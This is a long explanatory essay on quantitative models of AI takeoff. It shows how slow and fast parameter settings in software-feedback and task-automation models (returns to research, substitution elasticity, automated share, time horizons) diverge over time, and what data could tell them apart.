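# When slow and fast AI takeoff models begin to predict different things

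## What takeoff models compute, and what it means for two runs to separate

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating part of human cognitive work to automating all of it and beyond. A takeoff model simulates that period and produces a curve of AI capability over time. Its inputs are figures for the present, such as how much computing power AI developers have, and assumptions about how research effort turns into progress. The same model can give a takeoff of a decade or of a few months, depending on values that nobody has yet measured well. A slow run and a fast run can both fit the data up to today, so someone living through the early part of either would have trouble telling which it was.

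Every takeoff model has inputs, a rule and a loop. The inputs are computing power ("compute"), researchers, and the quality of the algorithms. Modellers often combine compute and algorithms into "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new training method gets the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

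The rule turns these inputs into better AI. A loose early version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the book, gives the rate at which intelligence improves as the effort going into the problem divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Newer models take their rule from growth economics, where research effort produces ideas and each further idea is harder to find.

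Takeoff models also include a feedback loop, in which AI adds to the research effort that produces better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described this kind of "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time taken by one trip around the loop the generation time. It ranges from seconds to redesign the software scaffold around a model, to months to find a better training process, to decades to replace today's chip-making technology. If the generation time cannot shrink towards zero, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date, whereas in some simpler models it does.

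*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents a model built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that extends an earlier forecast known as Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors estimated the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, how fast better algorithms lower that requirement, and how fast the largest training runs grow. AGI here means AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, and the forecast has it arriving when the largest training runs reach the required compute. Bio Anchors let algorithms and hardware improve at fixed rates. In Davidson's model, both respond to research spending, which rises as AGI comes closer, and AI systems that fall short of AGI take over part of the research. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, puts a compute-based account of AI development inside a model of the whole economy,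 which calculates investment instead of taking it as an input.

### Slow and fast

Researchers use "slow" and "fast" for at least three different measurements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, compares two of them. Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls decades to centuries slow, months to years moderate, and minutes to days fast. Paul Christiano, in a 2018 blog post, used economic output instead. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year, though a four-year doubling would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. Davidson gives a duration without labeling it slow or fast. He measures the time from when AI could readily perform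 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could perform 100%.

The same scenario can get different labels. Davidson's best guess is roughly three years from 20% to 100%, then less than a year to superintelligence. Bostrom starts timing at human level, so only the last stretch counts, and it qualifies as moderate. Christiano's test depends on how much of the new capability firms and governments use. Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff", and expects deployment across the economy to take around ten years even if the capability takes three, provided the AI is aligned with human aims. Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between takeoff and diffusion, and note that capability could advance quickly inside a laboratory while the economy outside hardly changes.

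Under Christiano's test, a takeoff can also count as fast even when AI output grows at a constant rate, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows with a toy economy. Suppose AI output simply adds to human output, human output stays constant, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from matching human output to three times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the economy grew by a factor of about 1.98 in those four years. That is just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI output grew 2.9-fold a year instead, the takeoff would count as slow.

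A takeoff can be continuous and still be fast. Davidson put about 15% on a takeoff of under a year even without sudden kinks in progress. His best guess is that 100%-AI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of 20%-AI. He thinks effective compute on training runs will probably grow more than fivefold a year in that period, and possibly a hundredfold. At a constant fivefold a year, closing the gap takes a little under six years, and at a hundredfold it takes two. He also considers a much smaller gap. Human brains have about three times the synapses of chimpanzee brains, and making a model three times larger takes about ten times the training compute. If that were the whole gap, closing it would take about seventeen months at fivefold growth and six months at a hundredfold. Davidson acknowledges that the comparison has a weakness, since it puts intelligence on a single scale. AI may be far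 better at some tasks than at others, and may reach 20% through its strengths long before it can manage the rest.

Any statement about an automated share also has to specify which tasks it covers. Davidson gave even odds that takeoff lasts less than three years when measured over cognitive tasks in the global economy, but about 30% when measured over AI research tasks alone. He expects AI to automate AI research earlier than the economy at large, so by the time the automated share of the economy reaches 20%, the feedback loop in AI research is already fast, and the measured takeoff leaves out the slow early period.

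### When and how fast

The date of full automation doesn't determine the pace of automation around it. Two runs could both reach full automation ten years from now, with AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks after two years in one run but only in the ninth year in the other. The difference doesn't matter to a forecaster who only wants the arrival date, but a government planning its response gets eight years of partly automated work in the first run and one year in the second. Takeoffs of the same length can also happen at different times, since a three-year takeoff can start soon or in the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues make this point about *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario with very early dates, which they think may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

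In the models, though, it is hard to change the timing of takeoff without also changing its speed. Davidson's median assumption was that training AGI would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. With about 10^31 instead, his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year rises from roughly 25% to 40%. This is partly because some sources of rapid progress run out. Developers can raise the fraction of the world's chips that they use for training only until they are using most of them, and hardware may approach the limits of its current design. If AGI is hard to reach, less room for these kinds of growth will remain when takeoff starts. Changing a parameter to get a faster takeoff will therefore usually shift the arrival date as well, and two curves that lie apart on a chart may differ in timing, speed or both.

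### Matched settings

To compare slow and fast takeoff, we can run one model with two sets of parameter values, one slow and one fast, each adjusted to reproduce the data up to today. We then find the date and the automated share of work at which the two runs diverge, and identify which measure would show the difference, such as a benchmark, a survey of developers or company spending figures.

Without the adjustment to a common starting rate, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Suppose software efficiency initially doubles every twelve months in the slow setting and every six in the fast one. After two years, software is four times as efficient as today's in the slow run and sixteen times in the fast run. That gap would be the same with the feedback loop switched off in both runs, because it comes from their incompatible assumptions about the present. If the true doubling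 time today is eight months, both assumptions are already wrong, and we don't need to wait two years to find out. If both runs start at eight months, any later gap comes from the feedback.

Matching runs to the observed pace of progress also requires compensating changes. A fast setting often has AI speeding up research more today, so something else, such as human researchers, must contribute less to keep the total pace the same. Matched runs can then have the same rate of progress today but differ in how much of it is due to AI.

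"Reproduces the data" can also mean more than one thing. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple feedback model and an illustrative doubling time for AI software of 4.5 months. One way to match that figure is to set the initial growth rate to the one that would give a doubling in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. But feedback raises the rate along the way, so the first doubling takes only 3.94 months, and the curve goes to infinity after 16.65 months. The other way is to require that the first doubling take 4.5 months, in which case the curve goes to infinity after 19.00 months. (The model stops applying at that point, and Li and colleagues say that their numbers are not forecasts.) The feedback strength and the headline doubling time are the same in both cases, yet the end date moves by more than two months. A claim that two runs match therefore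 needs to state which quantity they match on and over what period.

Even with that fixed, many settings remain possible. Sarma and colleagues note that two numbers in Davidson's model, the rate and ceiling of research automation, are highly uncertain but dominate its output. Historical data constrain them only weakly, because AI did little of the research for most of the period the data cover.

### Three senses of divergence

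"The runs diverge" can mean that the two curves differ, however slightly. If the feedback strengths differ, the curves already differ in some decimal place a day after the runs begin, so the date of this divergence isn't useful.

A more useful definition of separation is visible divergence, the point at which two matched runs differ by more than the error in the available measurements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that estimates of how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance vary by an order of magnitude across sources. Two runs whose rates differ threefold could therefore both be consistent with the available estimates. Better data would make the divergence visible earlier, even with no change in the AI systems.

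Noise is only part of the error, since the quantity people can count may not be the one in the model. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. As Li and colleagues point out, even an exact count would not give an estimate of effective research labour, the quantity that drives their equations. Because the relation between the two is unknown, the count can't reveal a gap in effective research labour between two runs.

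In the strictest sense, two runs separate when the data no longer fit one of them under any permitted adjustment. Runs can visibly diverge without meeting this standard. Suppose that measurements follow the fast curve. A defender of the slow setting can raise the starting growth rate a little, or attribute the extra progress to a burst of spending, and the slow run may fit again. The slow setting is ruled out only when every adjustment that would restore the fit falls outside what the defender counts as slow. Those limits have to be set before the data arrive, because otherwise the defender could keep adjusting indefinitely.

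Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Whether a feedback process reaches infinity in finite time depends on the whole relation between capability and its growth, including at levels nobody has reached. Weak returns in the range observed so far could give way to strong ones later, or the reverse. Ord's example is a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and is finite at every date.

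That argument is about the far end of the curve, and two settings can give importantly different predictions long before that. It does mean that whether data rule out a setting always depends on the chosen model. The same data can rule out the slow settings of one equation but not those of another. Ord still counts increasing returns, measured over some range, as limited evidence for an explosion. He would also consider how those returns have been changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

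## How long two settings agree in the simplest feedback model

The simplest feedback model is a single equation, which economists call an idea production function:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the effective amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is lower, the gain is smaller because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff improves the software by the same percentage every year, but if β is above 0, that percentage falls as A rises. Ord traces the equation to Jones, an economist who suggested in 1995 that a growing population keeps technology growing even though ideas get harder to find.

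The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β. The equation makes A^β grow in step with the accumulated total of E^λ. Doubling the labour at every date therefore multiplies A^β by about 2^λ, and A itself by about 2^(λ/β). So r is the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles once. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, though both equal 1 when λ equals β.)

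Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set E = kA, where k is a constant. If A measures how cheaply AI runs, this is straightforward, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If A measures how cheaply AI trains, better software gives more capable researchers, not more of them. Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to assume that effective labour still rises in proportion. Substituting kA for E gives

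dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β = β(r − 1) and c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, cA^ε, so everything depends on the sign of ε. If r is below 1, ε is negative, and each doubling of A lowers the growth rate. Software keeps improving, but ever more slowly. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate never changes and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For a run that starts at A = 1 with growth rate g₀, the solution is

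ln A = −(1/ε) ln(1 − εg₀t)

When ε is positive, the expression inside the second logarithm falls to zero at t = 1/(εg₀), and A goes to infinity there.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give r = 1.386 and ε = 0.39. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software improvements raise training efficiency. The first nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. The infinitely many remaining doublings would fit into roughly the next two months.

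The last stretch before the infinity isn't a forecast. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware runs at a finite speed and that researchers must solve some problems in sequence. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software nears physical limits. Ord compares the infinity to singularities in physics, where some process missing from the model must have taken over by that point. The equation could still describe many doublings before then.

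### The gap between matched runs

To match a slow and a fast run, start both at A = 1 with the same growth rate g₀. They then differ only in ε. The growth rate begins to change at a speed of εg₀², and adding up its effect over time gives, for small t,

ln A ≈ g₀t + εg₀²t²/2

The first term is the same in both runs. Subtracting one run from the other leaves

gap in ln A ≈ (Δε) g₀²t²/2

where Δε is the difference between the two values of ε. The gap grows with the square of the time since AI took over the research. Two cars that pass a sign at the same speed, one accelerating and the other braking, separate in the same way: the difference in speed builds up steadily, and the distance between them starts out tiny.

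This example uses the 4.5-month doubling time as the initial growth rate, so g₀ = 0.154 per month. Both runs use β = 1.01. The fast setting has r = 1.386 and ε = 0.39, and the slow setting has r = 0.727 and ε = −0.276. The table shows how many times software quality has doubled in each run and under steady exponential growth.

| Months since full automation | Slow run (r = 0.727) | Steady exponential (r = 1) | Fast run (r = 1.386) | Gap, fast minus slow | Fast run's A as a multiple of slow run's |
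|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.65 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.15 | 2.67 | 4.72 | 2.6 | 5.9 |

After three months the fast run's software is 8% better than the slow run's, a difference too small to show up in almost any present estimate of software progress. The fast run's software is twice as good after about 8.4 months and nearly six times as good by the end of the year. The approximate formula gives gaps of 0.10, 0.41 and 1.64 doublings for the three rows. It works well at first but later underestimates the gap because it leaves out the increase in the fast run's acceleration.

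The growth rates diverge sooner than the levels. At six months, the fast run's doubling time is 2.9 months and the slow run's is 5.6 months. But an observer has to estimate growth rates from changes in the level over some period, and over the first six months the two runs complete 1.65 and 1.19 doublings, a smaller relative gap.

The slow run also stays close to the steady exponential for much longer than the fast run does. After a year it is only half a doubling behind, while the fast run is two doublings ahead. A year of data might therefore be enough to detect a strong acceleration but not to tell a mild slowdown from no change.

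Because the gap between the runs grows with the square of time, a measurement with a quarter of the error would reveal it in about half the time. Every date scales with the initial doubling time, so if software initially doubled every nine months instead of every 4.5, the twofold lead would arrive after about 17 months. Closer settings also take longer to diverge: with r = 1.1 and r = 0.9 and a 4.5-month initial doubling time, a twofold difference takes about 17 months, even though one run is heading for an explosion and the other is slowing down.

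### What the example assumes

In the example, AI does all the research from the first day, but real automation comes in stages, which weakens the feedback early on. The runs also start at today's pace, although full automation would probably change it. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's computers could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if expert-level AI needed about as much computing power as current systems.

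With λ = 1.40, that thousandfold jump in labour would make progress about 16,000 times faster overnight, which is absurd. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) object that the model puts no limit on how much research people or AIs can do in parallel, so enough researchers could produce almost any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality they would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Economists built the model for whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year. Starting both runs at today's pace avoids the absurd result but leaves out a possible early jump, which could be large in either setting.

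The example also holds computing power fixed, as does Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from using more compute and half from better software, and simulate only the software half. The two research inputs in their model are cognitive labour, which grows in proportion to software quality, and compute for experiments, which stays constant.

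Whether research can accelerate under those conditions depends on how much it relies on experiments. Ho and Whitfill illustrate this with a standard production function in which compute has a weight of about two thirds and labour one third. If only labour grows, each percentage increase in it counts for a third as much, so whether an explosion occurs depends on r/3 instead of r. In the worked example, this makes both runs slow, with effective returns of 0.46 and 0.24, and after a year they are only about 0.2 doublings apart. If research depends this heavily on compute, two settings with very different values of r would be practically indistinguishable for the first year.

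### Published estimates of r

In 2025, Eth and Davidson assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and asked what it would take for progress to explode. In this model, progress explodes if r is above 1. Estimating r requires historical data on research input and software progress. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling as a stand-in for research effort, and compared it with estimates of how fast software improved in each field. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

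The 90% intervals are wide. One runs from 0.727 to 2.094 and another from 0.380 to 2.708. Only the interval for language models, 1.069 to 3.212, lies entirely above 1. The slow setting in the example is the bottom of the first interval, and the fast setting comes from averaging λ and β across the three fields. The same data are therefore consistent with both acceleration and slowdown.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic units, compute spending grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by about 0.85, while the efficiency of training language models improved by about 1.1. Compute again gets a two-thirds weight because it makes up about that share of research spending, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending should match its contribution. The combined input therefore grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives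 an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold, before any adjustment for fixed compute. That adjustment divides the paper-based estimates by three, which puts all the central values below 1. The top of the language-model interval falls from 3.212 to 1.07, still above 1.

A newer estimate is also close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the returns for efficiency alone at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Its model leaves out the role of compute in experiments and requires AI to keep mastering new research tasks as well as becoming cheaper to run. A self-sustaining explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations.

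The errors in these estimates could bias r in either direction. Paper counts miss ideas that cross from one field to another. Language models, for instance, commonly use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision. The OpenAI figures leave out academic research, whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of the companies. Including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and so raise r. But Chan and colleagues warn that compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some apparent software progress may have depended on bigger computers. With compute fixed, r would then be lower than the historical figure. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them could raise r.

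Knowing r precisely would not be enough to date the blow-up, because the speed of the acceleration depends on β(r − 1). Growth models usually restrict λ to at most 1, since extra researchers tend to get in each other's way, but Chan and colleagues use an average of 1.40. Keeping r at 1.386 and setting λ to 1 lowers β to 0.72 and ε to 0.28. This moves the blow-up from 16.65 months to about 23, and a matched slow run would take longer to separate from it.

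As an illustration, Li and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the first of the three intervals, 0.727 to 2.094, and find a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. When it does, the median time to the blow-up is 17.3 months, but 15% of cases take more than five years and about 7% take more than ten. The long waits come from values of r only slightly above 1, where the model is certain to explode but would look like ordinary exponential growth for years.

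### A delay in deployment

New software can't speed up research until someone deploys it, and for a newly trained model that can take a while. Training runs at the frontier can last three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay D to the equation, so that the researchers at work today run on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's frontier:

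dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) [kA(t−D)]^λ

No value of r produces a blow-up in this model, however short the delay. During any stretch of length D, the research labour depends on software that already existed when the stretch began. That labour is finite, so it can only raise A by a finite amount. Every date is a finite number of these stretches away, so A is finite at every date. This illustrates Ord's point that infinite growth requires the time around the loop to shrink towards zero.

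The fast run still outpaces any exponential, because over the long run ln A is multiplied by r in each period of length D. With r = 1.386 and a three-month delay, ln A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The run approaches that pace slowly. For example, if software quality was doubling every 4.5 months before full automation, going from ten completed doublings to twenty takes about nine months.

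The delay also means the two runs take longer to visibly diverge. Suppose that software doubled every 4.5 months up to the first day of full automation, and that the AI doing the research is always three months behind the frontier. With the settings from the table, the fast run completes about 3.6 doublings in the first year instead of 4.7. The slow run completes about 2.2, almost the same as without the delay. The gap after a year falls from 2.6 doublings to 1.3. The gap after three months is still about 0.1 doublings, because the delay mostly reduces the acceleration that would have come later.

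The result applies only if all the feedback passes through the delay. Li and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover systems with an additional instantaneous channel. Some improvements come close to creating one, since a change to the software tools around a model, or a more efficient way of running it, can reach the automated researchers almost at once. Chan and colleagues also suggest that developers could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though they say it is unclear how far that can go.

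## How the automated share of research sets the moment of separation

The simple feedback equation describes research after AI has taken over all of it. Until then, as long as research can't go on without people doing part of the work, better AI speeds it up only a little. Suppose researchers on every project spend half their time coding and half deciding which experiments to run. If AI does the coding instantly and for free, they can spend all their time on decisions and finish twice as many projects. If the AI then becomes a thousand times cheaper to run, they still finish only twice as many. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a similar example, in which computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

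In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI builds this bottleneck into the feedback equation. In his model, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α, the automated share of AI research. L is the number of human researchers, and X is AI labour in researcher-equivalents. X is the same as effective compute, except that it counts only the chips that run finished models, not those that train new ones or run experiments. L and the number of chips stay fixed, so X grows only when AI becomes more efficient.

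The substitution elasticity σ sets how far plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. Tadepalli keeps σ below 1, which means that every task is essential. If the developer assigns people and AI to tasks as well as possible, research capacity is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

until α reaches X/(L + X). Beyond that share, AI labour is so thin on each automated task that people do best to help out there, and capacity is simply L + X.

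### The ceiling

Because σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, and the first term shrinks to nothing as AI labour grows. With unlimited AI labour, the formula leaves

R = L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

This is a ceiling on research capacity that depends only on the human researchers and the share of tasks left to them. At σ = 0 and α = 50%, the ceiling is 2L, as in the coding example. At σ = 0.61, which Tadepalli uses as a baseline, it is about 5.9L. Each remaining task still gets twice the human labour, and substitution accounts for the other factor of almost three. Researchers with unlimited coding help could, for instance, run many more experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

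The table shows research capacity as a multiple of what the human researchers could do without AI. The two ceiling columns show capacity with unlimited effective compute. The last two columns show capacity with ten times as much AI labour as human labour.

| Automated share of AI research | Ceiling, σ = 0 | Ceiling, σ = 0.61 | Capacity with X = 10L, σ = 0.61 | Gain in that capacity if AI efficiency doubles |
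|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1% |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 11% |
| 80% | 5 | 62 | 9.9 | 56% |
| 95% | 20 | 2,200 | 11 | 91% |

The feedback is weak at first, as the last column shows. When AI can do a fifth of the research tasks, doubling its efficiency raises research capacity by about 1%. At full automation, the same improvement would double research capacity.

With σ = 0 as the slow setting and σ = 0.61 as the fast one, the ceilings on research capacity differ by a factor of 1.4 at a 20% automated share, a gap that would be hard to detect in today's estimates of the pace of progress. The factor reaches 2 at a share of about 36%, 12 at 80% and over 100 at 95%. If AI can already do 20% of the tasks and both runs are matched to today's pace, the matching removes this early difference, and the factor reaches 2 only at a share of about 49%. A gap in the software itself takes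 longer to appear.

With limited AI labour, the gap between the two settings stays fairly small. At X = 10L, the fast setting has at most about 2.4 times the capacity of the slow one, when the automated share is around 65%. By 95% they are equal, because both have a capacity of L + X, or eleven times the capacity of the human researchers alone. A difference in σ therefore matters most when AI can do a large part of the research but not nearly all of it, and when AI labour is abundant.

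### Efficiency and capability

In Tadepalli's model, both X and α depend on the level of AI technology, A. A 1% rise in A makes AI η% more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The automated share therefore approaches 100% without ever getting there. Research capacity R replaces the research labour E in the feedback equation, with the same exponents λ and β as before. With chips and human researchers fixed, a software intelligence explosion then requires both

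λη/β > 1 (efficiency) and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1 (capability)

Both are returns to research, like r. The efficiency return counts doublings of AI labour, and the capability return counts doublings of the ceiling.

Gains in AI efficiency and the automation of new tasks cannot replace each other. If AI becomes more efficient but learns new tasks too slowly, AI labour piles up on the automated tasks, and the tasks left to people hold research back. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If AI learns new tasks quickly but becomes no more efficient, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more of them. Even an AI that could do almost every task would add only X to the human researchers' L, and a research staff of fixed size makes ever slower progress as ideas get harder to find. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

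Tadepalli estimates both returns from growth rates. Efficiency has grown by about 0.92 log units a year and research staff by 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives the efficiency return of 1.07. The capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. At 3.45, each doubling of cumulative research divides the human-only share by about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about elevenfold. Actual capacity rises by less, because the ceiling is what capacity would be with unlimited AI labour.

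Tadepalli's simulations draw the inputs 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. The draws that end in an explosion are the 49% that meet both conditions. Another 37% meet only the capability condition, 7% only the efficiency condition, and 7% neither. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the chosen ranges and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. Some of the growth rates also come from different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. The finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws is more robust, because it doesn't depend on whether either return exceeds 1.

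### Two runs with the same early acceleration

The formula for R also shows when runs with different efficiency returns would diverge. The slow run here has an efficiency return of 0.5 and the fast run has 1.5, both inside Tadepalli's interval. Both runs have a capability return of 3.45 and σ = 0.61. Progress eventually fizzles out in the slow run and explodes in the fast one. The next table gives each run's return at a particular moment, on the same scale as r, so progress is speeding up wherever the figure is above 1. At each automated share, both runs have ten times as much AI labour as human labour.

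| Automated share of AI research | Slow run (efficiency return 0.5) | Fast run (efficiency return 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.06 | 3.09 |
| 50% | 2.26 | 2.44 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 1.51 |

The two runs are almost the same until AI can do about half of research tasks. Both accelerate strongly up to that point, so seeing research speed up between 20% and 50% automation gives almost no evidence about which run is under way. Early on, most of the gain comes from handing more tasks to AI, and efficiency hardly matters because AI labour isn't what limits research. As the human share shrinks, that source of growth runs out, and growth comes to depend mainly on efficiency. The slow run begins to decelerate when AI can do roughly three quarters of the tasks.

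Research may not have reached this early acceleration yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from the speed-ups that AI engineers report gives about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. They think this figure has been rising, but stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

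Their model also includes the need for experiment compute, which could hold research back even when AI can do nearly all the tasks. Tadepalli's model leaves out this need. It also can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, the ability to choose directions and experiments better than the best people, because it treats an AI that outdoes people at a task only as a more efficient AI.

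### From time horizon to automated share

Nobody has a full record of which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation organisation METR estimates it at 50% success on a suite of software and research tasks. To convert the horizon into a share, Tadepalli weights tasks by the hours they take and assumes that AI can do all tasks shorter than its horizon and only those. He also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work-hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k).

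Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human work, 1 − 2^(−k). Tadepalli's estimate is k = 1.31, which makes that fraction about 60%. Going from 50% to 95% automated cuts the human share tenfold, from 50% to 5%, which takes ln 10/(1.31 × ln 2), or about 2.5 doublings. METR's horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and at that pace 2.5 doublings take about 11 months. The ceiling for σ = 0.61 would rise from 5.9 to 2,200 in that time.

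Part of the growth in the horizon comes from larger training runs, though, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software. If compute stopped growing, the same 2.5 doublings would take about two years. They would take 16 months instead of 11 at the doubling time for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, which was 196 days.

The estimate of k rests on little data. Tadepalli fitted it to the 15 tasks in METR's suite that took people more than four hours, out of 96 with measured human times. Starting the fit at two hours lowers k to 0.73, and starting it at one hour lowers it to 0.52. With k = 0.52, a doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and going from 50% to 95% takes 27 months at the 131-day pace. The longest task with a measured time took 18.5 hours. METR's suite has 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, but only five of them have measured human times. Leaving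 out the longest tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is, which raises k and makes automation look faster.

Two other sources give different slopes. In a METR study, experienced open-source developers recorded their times on 246 real issues, which gives k = 1.87. The developers were asked to bring issues of at most two hours, so the sample underrepresents long tasks by design. GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, gives 1.34, but that figure counts tasks instead of hours. In an exact Pareto distribution, weighting by hours lowers the index by one, to about 0.34 here. (In METR's small sample, the same change lowers it only from 1.74 to 1.31.) At 0.34, going from 50% to 95% takes about three and a half years.

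These slopes also affect whether an explosion can happen. With k = 0.52 and other parameters at baseline, the capability return falls from 3.45 to about 1.4. It drops below 1 if k is under about 0.38, or if k is 0.52 and σ is 0. Tadepalli's finding that capability progress is probably fast enough therefore depends on the tail of long tasks being thin, and on plentiful automated work substituting for some of the work that only people can do.

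The fitted curve also implies how much research an AI could do at each horizon, and these levels look less plausible than the curve's slope. In METR's suite, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours. If AI research had the same mix of task lengths, an AI with a horizon of 5.4 hours could do half of it, and one with a horizon of 31 hours, less than a working week, could do 95%. Many research projects take months. If a long project breaks down into short tasks, an AI with a modest horizon could do much of it. But somebody has to divide the project and put the pieces together, and the suite contains little of that work. METR says its tasks, unlike most real work, have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context.

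Tadepalli points out that horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at the same rate, so requiring a higher success rate delays automation without changing its pace. If research needed enough reliability to cut the usable horizon to a fifth, the automated share would reach any given level 2.3 doublings later, or about ten months at 131 days per doubling.

### Weak links

Economists have used the same kind of task model for the whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to argue that bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation on growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the essential tasks "weak links" and set σ at 0.3. At that value, the ceilings on research capacity would be 1.4, 2.7,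 10 and 72 at the four shares in the first table.

In their best-known calculation, AI does a third of the economy's work, by value, with infinite productivity, but output rises by only about 18%. This assumes that the people whose work AI takes over don't move to the remaining tasks. If they did, as in Tadepalli's ceiling, output would rise by about 78%, which is still small for infinite productivity.

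Jones and Tonetti also simulate three futures. In the first, AI and other machines eventually do every task. In the second, people always keep 3% of the tasks, and in the third, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If automation continues at the pace of US private business since 1950, income per person is indistinguishable across the three futures for 75 years, and in 2060 it is only 13% above its old trend. Even if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, income becomes infinite only shortly before 2060, and never does if some essential tasks always need people.

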